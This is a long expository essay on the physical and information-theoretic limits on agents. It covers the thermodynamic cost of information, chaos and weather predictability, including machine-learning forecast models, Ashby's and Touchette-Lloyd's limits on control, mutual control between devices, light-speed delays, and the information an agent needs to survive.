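In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box containing one molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and checks which side the molecule is on. It then attaches a pulley so that the molecule lifts a weight as it pushes the partition into the empty half. This extracts up to kT ln 2 of work from the heat of the surroundings. The box is then back in its starting state, but the demon's memory still holds "left" or "right". The demon has to reset its memory to blank before the next cycle, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work, so it gains nothing over a full cycle.

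John Earman and John Norton objected that the demon could avoid erasing anything by using two separate routines, one for each measurement result. The routine for "right" would end by changing a memory known to contain "right" into "left", which is a reversible step. Bennett answers that both routines then return to the same first instruction, so two states still merge into one, and that step must release heat. Earman and Norton also argued that a principle about information is unnecessary to defeat the demon if it obeys the second law, and insufficient if it doesn't. Bennett concedes that this argument has some merit, and defends Landauer's principle mainly as a way of showing where in the cycle the demon's gain disappears.

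Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, proved that measurement and erasure together require at least kT ln 2 of work for each bit of mutual information between the memory and the thing measured. Neither step has a minimum of its own, so the split between them can vary. Their example is a memory with two compartments, one for 0 and one for 1, and a single particle in one of them. If the compartments are the same size, measuring can require no work, and erasing a random bit requires kT ln 2. If the compartment for 0 fills four-fifths of the space, erasing requires no work on average, and measuring requires kT ln 2.

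The same result covers a demon that sometimes makes measurement errors. If it identifies the correct side nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits, as with the witness and the coin. It can then extract at most 0.53 kT ln 2 of work per cycle, and must use at least as much to measure and erase. The proof is rigorous for classical systems but needs an extra assumption for quantum ones.

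Some philosophers of physics reject this whole approach. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker argue that Maxwell's demon is possible. Kastner (2026), in *Maxwell's Demon*, replies that they treat the randomness of molecules as mere ignorance, which a better-informed being could overcome. She thinks the randomness is real and the demon still fails, but because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits it when it measures, not because it must erase information. Her view depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics.

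### What observing costs

A measuring device has to start in a known state, as kitchen scales have to start at zero, or its final state will not show what it measured. Guryanova, Friis and Huber (2018), in *Ideal Projective Measurements Have Infinite Resource Costs*, proved that a perfect quantum measurement requires at least part of the device to start in a state that is possible only at absolute zero. The third law of thermodynamics rules out reaching such a state with finite time, energy and complexity, so every real measurement has some chance of error.

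That chance can be very small. Suppose that the device has a pointer with two states whose energies differ by D, and that it measures a system that also has two states. Guryanova and colleagues derive a formula for the highest probability that the pointer shows the state the system is in after the measurement. In this case it is

C = 1/(1 + e^(−D/kT)).

If D is 2.2 times kT, the pointer can be right nine times in ten. If D is 13.8 times kT, it can be wrong as rarely as once in a million measurements. C would equal 1 only if D were infinite or the temperature were zero. An agent that learns about the world through such measurements can therefore never be completely certain of a result, but it can be certain enough for almost any purpose.

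Real measurements use far more energy than these minimums because they usually move a pointer made of an enormous number of atoms. *Impact of Information on Quantum Heat Engines* (2025) notes that a measurement can approach the Landauer bound only by taking longer or following a more complex procedure.

### Memories that predict nothing

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, found that a system also wastes energy by keeping information that will not help it predict. They consider a system in warm surroundings that responds to a changing signal. Its memory, I_mem, is the mutual information between its state and the present signal. Its predictive information, I_pred, is the mutual information between the same state and the next value of the signal. Each time the signal changes, the average work lost is

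W = kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred),

with both quantities in bits. They call the difference "nostalgia".

Suppose a sensor always records the current position of a switch, which is equally likely to be up or down. If the switch takes a new random position every second, the record contains one bit about the current position and none about the next, so the sensor loses kT ln 2 of energy each time. If the switch stays where it is nine times in ten, the record contains about 0.53 bits about the next position, and the loss falls to 0.47 kT ln 2, or about 1.3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The loss is zero if the switch never moves.

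*Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) concludes that a system becomes more efficient by forgetting whatever does not predict the future. However, I_mem in the formula covers only information about the signal's present value, so keeping a record of last year's weather that is unrelated to today's adds no dissipation. Still and colleagues also assume that the system does not influence the signal, which is rarely true of an agent that acts on its surroundings. Under their assumptions, a device with a memory can approach Landauer's limit only if it predicts as well as that memory allows.

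### Brains and chips

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's limit would allow that much power to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If the brain's synapses pass on 10^15 signals per second, a rough and generous estimate, each signal uses about seven million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The comparison is loose, since a signal between neurons may do more than a single erasure.

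Chips are further from the limit. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, modern computers use about a billion times the minimum energy. At that rate, 20 watts would power about 7 × 10^12 erasures per second. A chip could become a million times more efficient and still use a thousand times the minimum. A reversible computer could in principle use less than the minimum.

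Storage has similar room to improve. A one-terabyte laptop drive stores 8 × 10^12 bits, about a trillionth of what a kilogram of ordinary matter could hold with one bit in each nucleus.

The physical limits rule out perfection but very little else. A body with finite memory can't record infinitely many truths separately, and one with finite energy can't carry out infinitely many steps in a second. But no existing brain or computer performs badly because it has reached the Bekenstein bound or the Margolus-Levitin limit.

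### Why no part of the universe can simulate the whole

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same limits to everything within the cosmic horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us. If the average density is ρ and the universe has existed for a time t, this region has a volume of about (ct)³ and an energy of about ρc²(ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the number of operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total so far:

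operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

Lloyd calculates that a universe with a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years could have performed roughly 10^120 operations. If all its matter became radiation, it could store about 10^90 bits. Lloyd also gives a figure of 10^120 bits that includes information stored in gravity, but this depends on a quantum theory of gravity that does not exist yet. He estimated that all the computers built by 2001 had performed about 10^31 operations and could store about 10^21 bits.

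Lloyd argues that these totals are also the minimum numbers of bits and operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. A computer built from a tenth of all matter would have too few bits to hold the universe's complete state. It would also have only a tenth of the energy, so it could perform at most a tenth as many operations per second and would fall further and further behind the events it was supposed to predict.

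This argument is about simulating every step in full detail, which may take fewer than 10^120 operations. Most of the energy in the calculation is in the mass of protons and neutrons, and a simulation might not have to reproduce everything this energy could do. Lloyd calls it controversial to say that the universe actually performs that many operations. The limit on storage is harder to avoid, because even a computer that started from a compressed description of the world would need room for the result.

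A useful prediction rarely needs so much detail. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries in advance from the positions, speeds and masses of a few bodies, and ignore almost everything about the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth. Such shortcuts work for as long as the details they leave out have only small effects.

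## How chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so an initial error too small to measure can soon ruin a forecast. Physicists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and it happens even in fully deterministic systems. Small errors in an eclipse forecast, by contrast, stay small for centuries.

### The horizon formula

A very short rule can produce chaos. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.5376 and about 0.994. Starting from 0.300001 gives almost the same values at first, but the gap between the two sequences doubles at each step on average, so after about 20 steps they no longer resemble each other.

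In general, a small starting error δ₀ grows to about δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow, and for this rule it is ln 2 per step. If Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast is useful until δ₀e^(λT) = Δ, which gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The predictability horizon is the value of T when Δ is the typical error from always guessing the long-run average. After that time, a forecast is no better than guessing the average.

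Prediction time depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so making that error ten times smaller always adds the same amount of time, (ln 10)/λ or about 2.3/λ. For the rule above, that is 3.3 steps. Each extra bit of precision adds one step, so predicting 1,000 steps ahead requires knowing x to about 300 decimal places. Measurement limits prediction long before memory does, because any computer can store 300 digits but no instrument can measure anything that precisely.

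The formula also assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, list other sources of error, including rounding in the calculation, outside forces that the model ignores, and theories that nobody has tested in the relevant conditions. Laplace's intellect avoids these errors because it knows the exact laws and the exact state, but an agent with only approximate knowledge of them cannot expect its long-range predictions to be even roughly right.

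### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated how far ahead anyone could predict the path of an idealised pinball, as an example of a task on which even a superintelligence would face a low limit. The ball moves without friction among three disks of radius R = 2 centimetres, separated by gaps of L = 5 centimetres.

Two balls approach a disk of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They hit the disk at slightly different points, where the directions of the surface differ by an angle dθ = db/(R cos θ), with θ measuring how far the collision is from head-on. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. After crossing a gap of length L, they are about 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least 2L/R times the original distance, or five times if L is 2.5R.

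After N bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, becomes at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that was supposed to hit the centre might miss the disk.

| Starting error | Size in metres | Bounces until the error is 2.4 cm |
|---|---|---|
| a hair's width | 10^-4 | 3.4 |
| a micrometre | 10^-6 | 6.3 |
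| an atom's width | 10^-10 | 12 |
| a thousandth of an atom's width | 10^-13 | 16.3 |
| near the quantum limit | 10^-17 | 22 |

Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely than an atom's width would therefore add only about four bounces to the prediction. The real figures would be lower, because most collisions are not head-on and Heninger ignores errors in the ball's starting velocity.

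An agent could in principle place such a heavy ball more precisely than an atom's width, although Heninger claims that nobody could. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a ball of mass m whose position is uncertain by Δx has a velocity uncertainty of at least ħ/(2mΔx), so measuring the position too precisely would make the velocity too uncertain. For an 80-gram ball that crosses each gap in a twentieth of a second, the best compromise is a position error of about 10^-17 metres, which would let the agent predict about 22 bounces. An agent with atom-scale precision could predict at most 12, so a ten-million-fold improvement in precision would add only ten bounces.

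Quantum mechanics does limit how well the ball's motion can be predicted, however, and a better theory of that motion doesn't remove the limit. In quantum terms the ball is a small packet of waves. Heninger explains that the centre of the packet follows the ordinary path at first, while its width grows at the same rate as the errors in the classical calculation. Eventually the packet covers the whole table, and the theory gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place. Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on whether the outcome was already fixed, but no earlier measurement could have revealed it.

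This limit is the same for every observer. Ben could predict the counterpredictive device that Ann could not, but neither of them can know where the ball will be after 30 bounces until it gets there.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

For the pinball, better measurement always helps a little, at least until it reaches the quantum limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts face a harder limit. In his simplified model of turbulence, errors grow faster at small scales than at large ones, and they spread from small scales to large. A forecaster who removes the large errors is left with small ones that grow faster, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added three days and each later one added half as much as the one before, even infinitely many improvements would add only six days.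 Lorenz concluded that the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks, however small the starting errors. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim.

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. At that rate, errors grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 model left out some of the processes that make large storms grow and decay, as he later acknowledged. More realistic simulations give limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

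In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) used ICON, a forecasting model based on the equations of physics, to study how chaos limits weather prediction. They started five simulations from versions of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021 that differed by a thousandth of the size of the errors in today's starting data. In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance between the simulated winds grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, which means typical wind differences grew about 300-fold. The growth began in storm clouds and spread outwards. After two days it had slowed to a doubling roughly every day.

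They then ran coarser versions of ICON for 45 days, with ten different sizes of starting error. They counted a forecast as useful until the variance reached a quarter of its eventual level. Reducing today's starting errors up to tenfold steadily extended the useful forecast, but further reductions helped less, and the limit levelled off at 12 to 13 days. A more tolerant threshold would give a longer limit. The limit is also for a simulated atmosphere, since nobody can rerun the real one with a small change.

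Today's weather forecasts have not reached the point where reducing starting errors brings smaller gains. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, estimated that the butterfly effect would dominate only once starting errors fell to 10 or 20 per cent of their present size. Until then, because errors double about once a day, cutting starting errors tenfold should extend forecasts by roughly three days.

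### Thirty-day forecasts with hindsight

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now forecast at least as well as physics-based models. One of them, GraphCast, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model did better than the most accurate conventional single forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Researchers can also easily calculate how changing GraphCast's starting state would change its later errors.

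Vonich and Hakim used this to look for better starting states when the outcome was already known. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one they ran GraphCast, compared the forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated these steps. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases they used higher numerical precision and adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained useful, by the usual standard, for 27.5 days.

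Vonich and Hakim concluded that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for more than 30 days. Their method can't produce real forecasts, because it requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. The adjusted starting conditions may also compensate for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting mistakes in the weather data. When Vonich and Hakim gave these conditions to another network, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent. That largest reduction was on day four of the forecast, when GraphCast's error fell by 62 per cent.

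Selz and Craig raise a different objection, that learned models do not reproduce how errors grow in the atmosphere. In their 2023 test of Pangu-Weather, they again made the starting differences a thousandth of today's errors. The variance between forecasts only tripled in three days, and ended about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. In 2026 they tested five more learned models, including GraphCast. Some showed no limit on prediction. In others, errors grew rapidly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise and was unrelated to storms. In two models, it disappeared when they ran on a different kind of processor.

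Vonich and Hakim suggest that the slow growth may be realistic, because small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather patterns. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the training data leave out the small, fast processes through which errors grow. They tested this with a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on records of the system that varied in completeness. In the network trained only on the slow variables, recorded at long intervals, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The network trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

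A network can therefore forecast well and show slow error growth even when errors grow fast in the system it imitates, so GraphCast's slow error growth is poor evidence about the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Errors grew more like ICON's in the one-hour version than in the 24-hour version, and its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Part of that difference may arise simply because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can make a new error at each one.

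The latest results further weaken the case for 30 days. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and used hindsight to adjust GraphCast, separately for each of 36 starting times. This reduced the average error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when they adjusted only the starting state. Adjusting just 1,536 of the numbers GraphCast learned in training, about 0.004 per cent, removed 71 per cent of the error on day ten. Since small changes to the model work almost as well as changes to the starting state, the success of the adjusted states does not show that better measurements would have made the forecasts accurate.

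Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, GraphCast's improvement from changing the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit, because some of it may be overfitting, where the adjustments fit chance features of one month's weather. A limit of roughly two to three weeks still has better support, although that support comes from simulations.

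### What chaos leaves possible

Chaos makes it impossible to predict particular events far ahead, but averages and probabilities often remain predictable. Under the rule 4x(1 − x), almost every starting value leads to a long-run average of one half, and x is below a quarter exactly one-third of the time. We can know this without knowing what x will be after 1,000 steps. Similarly, a forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month can still use the historical records for that time of year. Heninger and Johnson note that for forecasts more than about ten days ahead, those records give a better guess than a detailed simulation.

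Between these extremes, forecasters use ensembles. They run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting states, and if 15 of 50 runs produce rain, they put the chance of rain at about 30 per cent. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that ensembles have some skill for up to 23 days. The percentages are reliable only if the runs drift apart at the right speed. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensemble models with a leading physics-based one, using a single starting date. For weather patterns 4,000 kilometres across or more, the spread between the learned models' runs grew realistically. At 400 kilometres, one learned model began with less than a tenth of the physics-based model's spread and never caught up.

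Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems even the long-run averages change unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started. In both cases, past records are a poor guide to the future.

An agent can also avoid the chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim for a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back to the flippers. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game", but it works because players can predict the outcome of these shots and don't have to predict how the ball would bounce among the disks.

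An agent that can't avoid chaos can measure again before its errors grow large. If a camera locates the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre before every bounce, each prediction of where the ball will be at the next bounce is accurate to about half a millimetre, and the hundredth prediction is as accurate as the first. Weather services similarly start new forecasts from fresh observations several times a day. An agent that can also act on what it sees can correct its course each time, so it never needs a long forecast.

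In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to steer a chaotic system with very small pushes. Such a system keeps passing close to repeating patterns but does not settle into any of them, because small deviations grow. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to the desired pattern and then nudge it back whenever it starts to drift away.

The rule from the beginning of this section, rx(1 − x) with r normally equal to 4, shows how this works. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there forever. If x is 0.751, the next values are about 0.748 and 0.754, and x soon moves far from 0.75. But if an agent sees 0.751 and raises r to 4.0107 for one step, the next value is almost exactly 0.75. By repeating this, with changes in r of well under one per cent, the agent can keep x within about twice its measurement error of 0.75 for as long as it keeps watching.

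The pushes can be small because the system is so sensitive, which is also why long forecasts fail. But small pushes can hold the system only in patterns that it already comes close to on its own. The agent also needs a parameter it can adjust, like r, and nobody has one for the weather.

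## Why no agent can control everything

To control any system, chaotic or not, an agent has to observe the system's state and have some way to change it. An agent can fail because it has too few ways to act, or because it doesn't know which of them to use. In the second case, its limited knowledge limits its power.

### Eight disturbances and two responses

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In the 1950s he worked out a simple limit on what an agent can control. Suppose a round dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and an agent wants it to stay at 0. Something turns the dial to one of the eight positions, and then the agent can leave it alone or turn it back by four. If the agent turns it back whenever it is at 4 or above, the dial ends up at 0, 1, 2 or 3.

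No other policy leaves fewer than four outcomes, because the agent must use one of the two responses for at least four of the eight disturbances. That response always moves the dial by the same amount, so four different starting positions lead to four different final positions.

The proof assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the agent meets them with the same response. On that condition, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a more general form:

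V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, measured as logarithms. K is buffering, the variety that the surroundings remove without the agent's help. Ashby summarized the result as "only variety can destroy variety." For the dial, V(D) is 3 bits, V(R) is 1 bit and K is 0, so the outcomes have at least 2 bits of variety, which means at least four outcomes.

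Now suppose the agent has a better motor that can turn the dial by any amount, but a sensor that reports only whether the dial is at 4 or above. The agent has eight possible responses but can choose only one for each of the two reports, so at least four outcomes are still possible. A stronger motor would not help, but two more bits of information would let the agent return the dial to 0 every time.

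Buffering works by breaking Ashby's condition. If springs pull the dial from every odd position to the even one below it, only four positions are left when the agent acts. K is then 1 bit, and the agent can reduce the outcomes to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety* treats such cases as conflicting with the idea that only variety can destroy variety. It gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in complicated surroundings with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

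The bacterium is weaker evidence against Ashby's law than it seems. It acts repeatedly, and ten choices between two actions make 1,024 possible sequences. It can also succeed by reaching any of many places, whereas Ashby's law concerns the number of outcomes that remain, whether or not the differences between them matter to the agent.

### What one bit of information can control

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar limit that also covers chance and unreliable sensors. In open-loop control, the controller acts without looking at the system. In closed-loop control, or feedback, its action depends on a measurement. Touchette and Lloyd ask how far each kind can reduce the system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state. If X is the system's state before the action and C is the controller's state, then

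ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Feedback can remove at most as much entropy from a system as the best open-loop action can, plus one bit for each bit of mutual information between the controller and the system.

Suppose the system is a fair coin, and the controller can either leave it alone or turn it over. Turning it over without looking leaves the uncertainty at one bit, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that looks can turn over every tail so that the coin always shows heads, which uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the controller relies on a witness who is right nine times in ten, the coin ends up heads nine times in ten. The witness's report provides about 0.53 bits, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

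Controllers often do worse than this. Suppose the coin already shows heads nine times in ten, and the witness is as reliable as before. The report still shares about 0.21 bits with the coin, but the controller can't use them to get heads more often. When the witness says "tails", the coin is as likely to show heads as tails, because real tails are as rare as mistakes. Whether or not the controller turns the coin over after such a report, it still ends up heads nine times in ten.

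A controller can also waste information it could have used. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd consider a sensor that measures how far a system is from its target. Suppose the sensor's typical error is as large as the typical deviation, and both follow a bell curve. If the controller corrects by the full reading, it replaces the deviation with the sensor's error and gains nothing. If it corrects by half the reading, the uncertainty falls by half a bit, which is all the information the sensor supplied.

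The longer paper is also more careful about what counts as the best open-loop action. ΔH_open has to be the largest reduction that one action could achieve from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups. A left lever moves a ball from cup 2 to cup 1 and otherwise does nothing. A right lever moves a ball from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from cup 1 to cup 3, and from cup 2 to cup 4. An agent that pulls either lever without looking reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. An agent that knows only which pair of cups, 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, contains the ball can choose the correct lever and be certain that the ball ends up in cup 1. With one bit of information, it removes 1.5 bits more uncertainty than the best blind pull. The bound still holds, because the left lever would remove a full bit if the ball were equally likely to be in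 cup 1 or cup 2.

When a controller acts repeatedly, only new information helps. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that correlations between measurements reduce what a series of them can achieve. A controller needs a steady supply of new information just to hold a chaotic system in place. For example, an agent keeping x near 0.75 under the rule 4x(1 − x) has to gather about one bit per step, because its errors double each time. Living cells face a comparable limit. According to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), how steady a cell can keep its number of molecules depends on how many signalling events it uses.

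An agent's memory limits its mutual information with anything else, so it also limits what the agent can do by feedback in one step. It doesn't limit brute force in the same way, because an agent can burn any book without reading it. Ignorance restricts an agent most when the agent has to treat different things differently, as when correcting the misprints in a library, which requires knowing where they are.

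Low entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient, since a coin that always lands on the wrong side has no entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other measures of cost. Touchette and Lloyd point out that, by Landauer's principle, the entropy an open-loop controller removes from a system must reappear in the controller or its surroundings. An agent can therefore put one part of the world in order only by adding disorder to another, so it can't put everything in order at once.

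### Control that includes knowing the result

Wolpert extended his theory of inference devices to control. A device semi-controls a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, it has a setup x that guarantees Γ = γ. To control Γ, the device must also reach a correct conclusion about what it has done. For every probe f and for each answer b, yes or no, it needs a setup that guarantees

Y = f(Γ) = b,

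where Y is the device's conclusion. Suppose a woman in a corridor has an unlabelled switch for a lamp in a locked room. One position turns the lamp on and the other turns it off, so she semi-controls the lamp. She controls it only if she can also tell which of the two she has done.

A device that controls Γ can also infer it, because inference requires a setup that guarantees a correct answer about Γ, and control requires one that also fixes which answer it is. Wolpert's impossibility results about inference therefore apply to control too. No device can control its own conclusion, because it would have to answer "Is your answer no?" correctly. Two devices cannot control each other's conclusions if they are distinguishable, meaning that neither device's setup restricts the other's.

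Wolpert's proof rules out two devices having power over each other only when each must also know what its power has achieved. Without that requirement, a device can semi-control its own conclusion, for example if one button makes it answer "yes" and another makes it answer "no". Two distinguishable devices can also semi-control each other's conclusions. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a lamp that displays their device's conclusion, and each holds the switch for the other's lamp. Ann can't make her own lamp report correctly on Ben's, because Ben controls her lamp, and Ben has the same problem with his.

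His Theorem 5 is about setups, which include a device's choices. Suppose Ann's device can force Ben's into any setup, and Ben's can do the same to Ann's. The theorem states that their setups then match one to one, so that each of Ann's occurs in exactly the same histories as one of Ben's. To see why, let b be any setup of Ben's device. Ann's device has a setup a that forces b, and Ben's has a setup b′ that forces a. Any history with b′ therefore contains a, and so b too. Since Ben's device has only one setup in each history, b′ is b, and a and b always occur together.

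Some driving-school cars have two steering wheels joined by a shaft. Turning either wheel turns the other, so together they set a single direction for the car. Similarly, if two agents could each dictate all the other's choices, they would have only one set of choices between them.

Wolpert adds that neither device would then fully control the other's setups. For full control, Ann's device would need to be able to force each of Ben's setups while answering "yes" when asked whether that setup had occurred. Each of his setups goes with only one of hers, so all of her setups would force a "yes", and her device could never answer "no".

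### Two agents with opposite aims

If Ann can guarantee an outcome no matter what Ben does, then Ben cannot guarantee that it won't happen. If he could, both could try, and the outcome would both happen and not happen. So at most one of them can be omnipotent, and neither is if each can guarantee some outcome against the other's opposition.

In Wolpert's terms, two distinguishable devices can't both semi-control the same quantity. If they could, there would be a history in which one device's setup forces one value and the other's forces a different value, which is impossible. Unlike his results about full control, this argument doesn't depend on what either device concludes.

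The argument still works if two omnipotent beings merely happen never to want opposite things, because it concerns what each of them could do. If they necessarily agree, some combinations of choices are impossible and the two beings are no longer distinguishable, so they would be more like the joined steering wheels than like two independent powers.

The argument does not rule out a single omnipotent being if nobody else can guarantee anything against it. Embodied agents can rarely guarantee much. A mule can refuse to move, but a strong enough team could drag it. Still, Ann is not omnipotent if Ben's resistance could ever succeed, even if he can't guarantee the opposite result. In a tug-of-war between equal teams, for example, neither side can guarantee a win.

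This argument has the weaker of the two forms in the hats example. It shows that Ann and Ben each have some outcomes they cannot secure, but every outcome might still be one that somebody can secure. Ann and Ben could also secure many things together that neither could secure alone, if they agreed.

### Distance and delay

A weak agent that is close to an event can often defeat a strong one far away, because the strong one's response arrives too late. To respond to something at distance d, an agent has to wait for the news to arrive and then for its response to travel back, which takes at least 2d/c, where c is the speed of light.

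Suppose an operator on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, ten light-minutes away. She sees each obstacle ten minutes late, and her command takes another ten minutes to arrive. If small errors in the vehicle's course double every two minutes, they grow about a thousandfold in those twenty minutes. To steer as accurately as a driver on the spot, she would have to measure the course about a thousand times more precisely, which takes ten extra bits. Engineers can avoid the delay by putting a controller on the vehicle, but then the operator no longer makes the decisions.

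The expansion of space is speeding up, so a signal sent today will never reach some galaxies, however long it travels. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we can never affect 95 per cent of the galaxies we can now observe. The part we can affect, which he calls the affectable universe, still contains about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10^21 stars.

*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance that light can travel between now and the end of the universe. It places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from a galaxy there reaches us at 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this horizon. We see them by light that left them long ago, and we will never see them as they are today. The same distance limits the signals we send, so nothing we send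 now can reach them.

These figures assume that the expansion will keep accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. They also overstate how much an agent could control, because a signal to a galaxy near the edge of the affectable universe would arrive too late for any reply to return. The sender could influence that galaxy but could never correct a mistake there. An agent that travelled to the galaxy could act there directly, but it would lose contact with home.

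Other agents could reduce an agent's reach further. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) considers where the territories of civilisations would meet if each expanded through space to gain as many resources as possible. He finds that if a young civilisation can see such a neighbour, the neighbour will almost always limit the newcomer's expansion to some extent. Even extreme distance makes surprisingly little difference to this conclusion. Light shows the neighbour as it was long ago, and it has presumably been expanding ever since. Faster travel would help the newcomer only up to a point, probably because the neighbour could travel faster too and had a head start.

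### What an agent needs to stay in existence

An embodied agent has to control its own body, because it must survive to keep acting. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) cites an estimate that for every arrangement of an E. coli bacterium's atoms that makes a living bacterium, there are about 2^46,000,000 that don't. A living thing therefore has to keep itself within a tiny fraction of its possible states.

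Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how much information a system needs to keep working. They start with the mutual information between the system and its surroundings, and imagine scrambling some of it while leaving everything else unchanged. They then look at the system's viability at some later time. They define viability as minus the system's entropy, because a system that could be in almost any state is unlikely to be in one of the few in which it still works. The semantic information is the smallest part of the original information that is enough to keep viability the same.

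A rock moved from one field to another lasts just as long. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy, but if it is moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it will be in much the same condition an hour later. A bird that has hidden food in a forest, however, would be more likely to die within the year if it were moved to an unfamiliar one, because its memories of where the food is would be useless there. By this measure, the bird's memory matters to its survival, while whatever correlations the rock and the hurricane have with their surroundings hardly matter.

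Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. It knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. But it can eat food up to one place away, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, which takes about 1.37 bits. Without that information, the agent may walk the wrong way and starve. In this model, the information is worth about 9.5 times the minimum it takes to acquire it.

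Information can save an agent far more energy than it takes to acquire. Suppose a hamburger with a million joules of energy is in one of two places, and the agent has time to visit only one. Learning the right place takes at least kT ln 2 of work, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An agent that guesses loses half a million joules on average. The minimum energy needed to acquire information is therefore negligible for survival, which depends on having the right information in time. An agent could have 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings and need only one of them to survive, the bit that tells it where its food is.

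The measure has weaknesses, some of which Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so reliably turning one into the other would not reduce viability by their definition. The result also depends on the period and system boundary a researcher chooses. The bird's hidden food matters over a year but perhaps not over an hour. The measure does not set a minimum amount of information that every embodied agent needs, since a rock can last for centuries with almost none.

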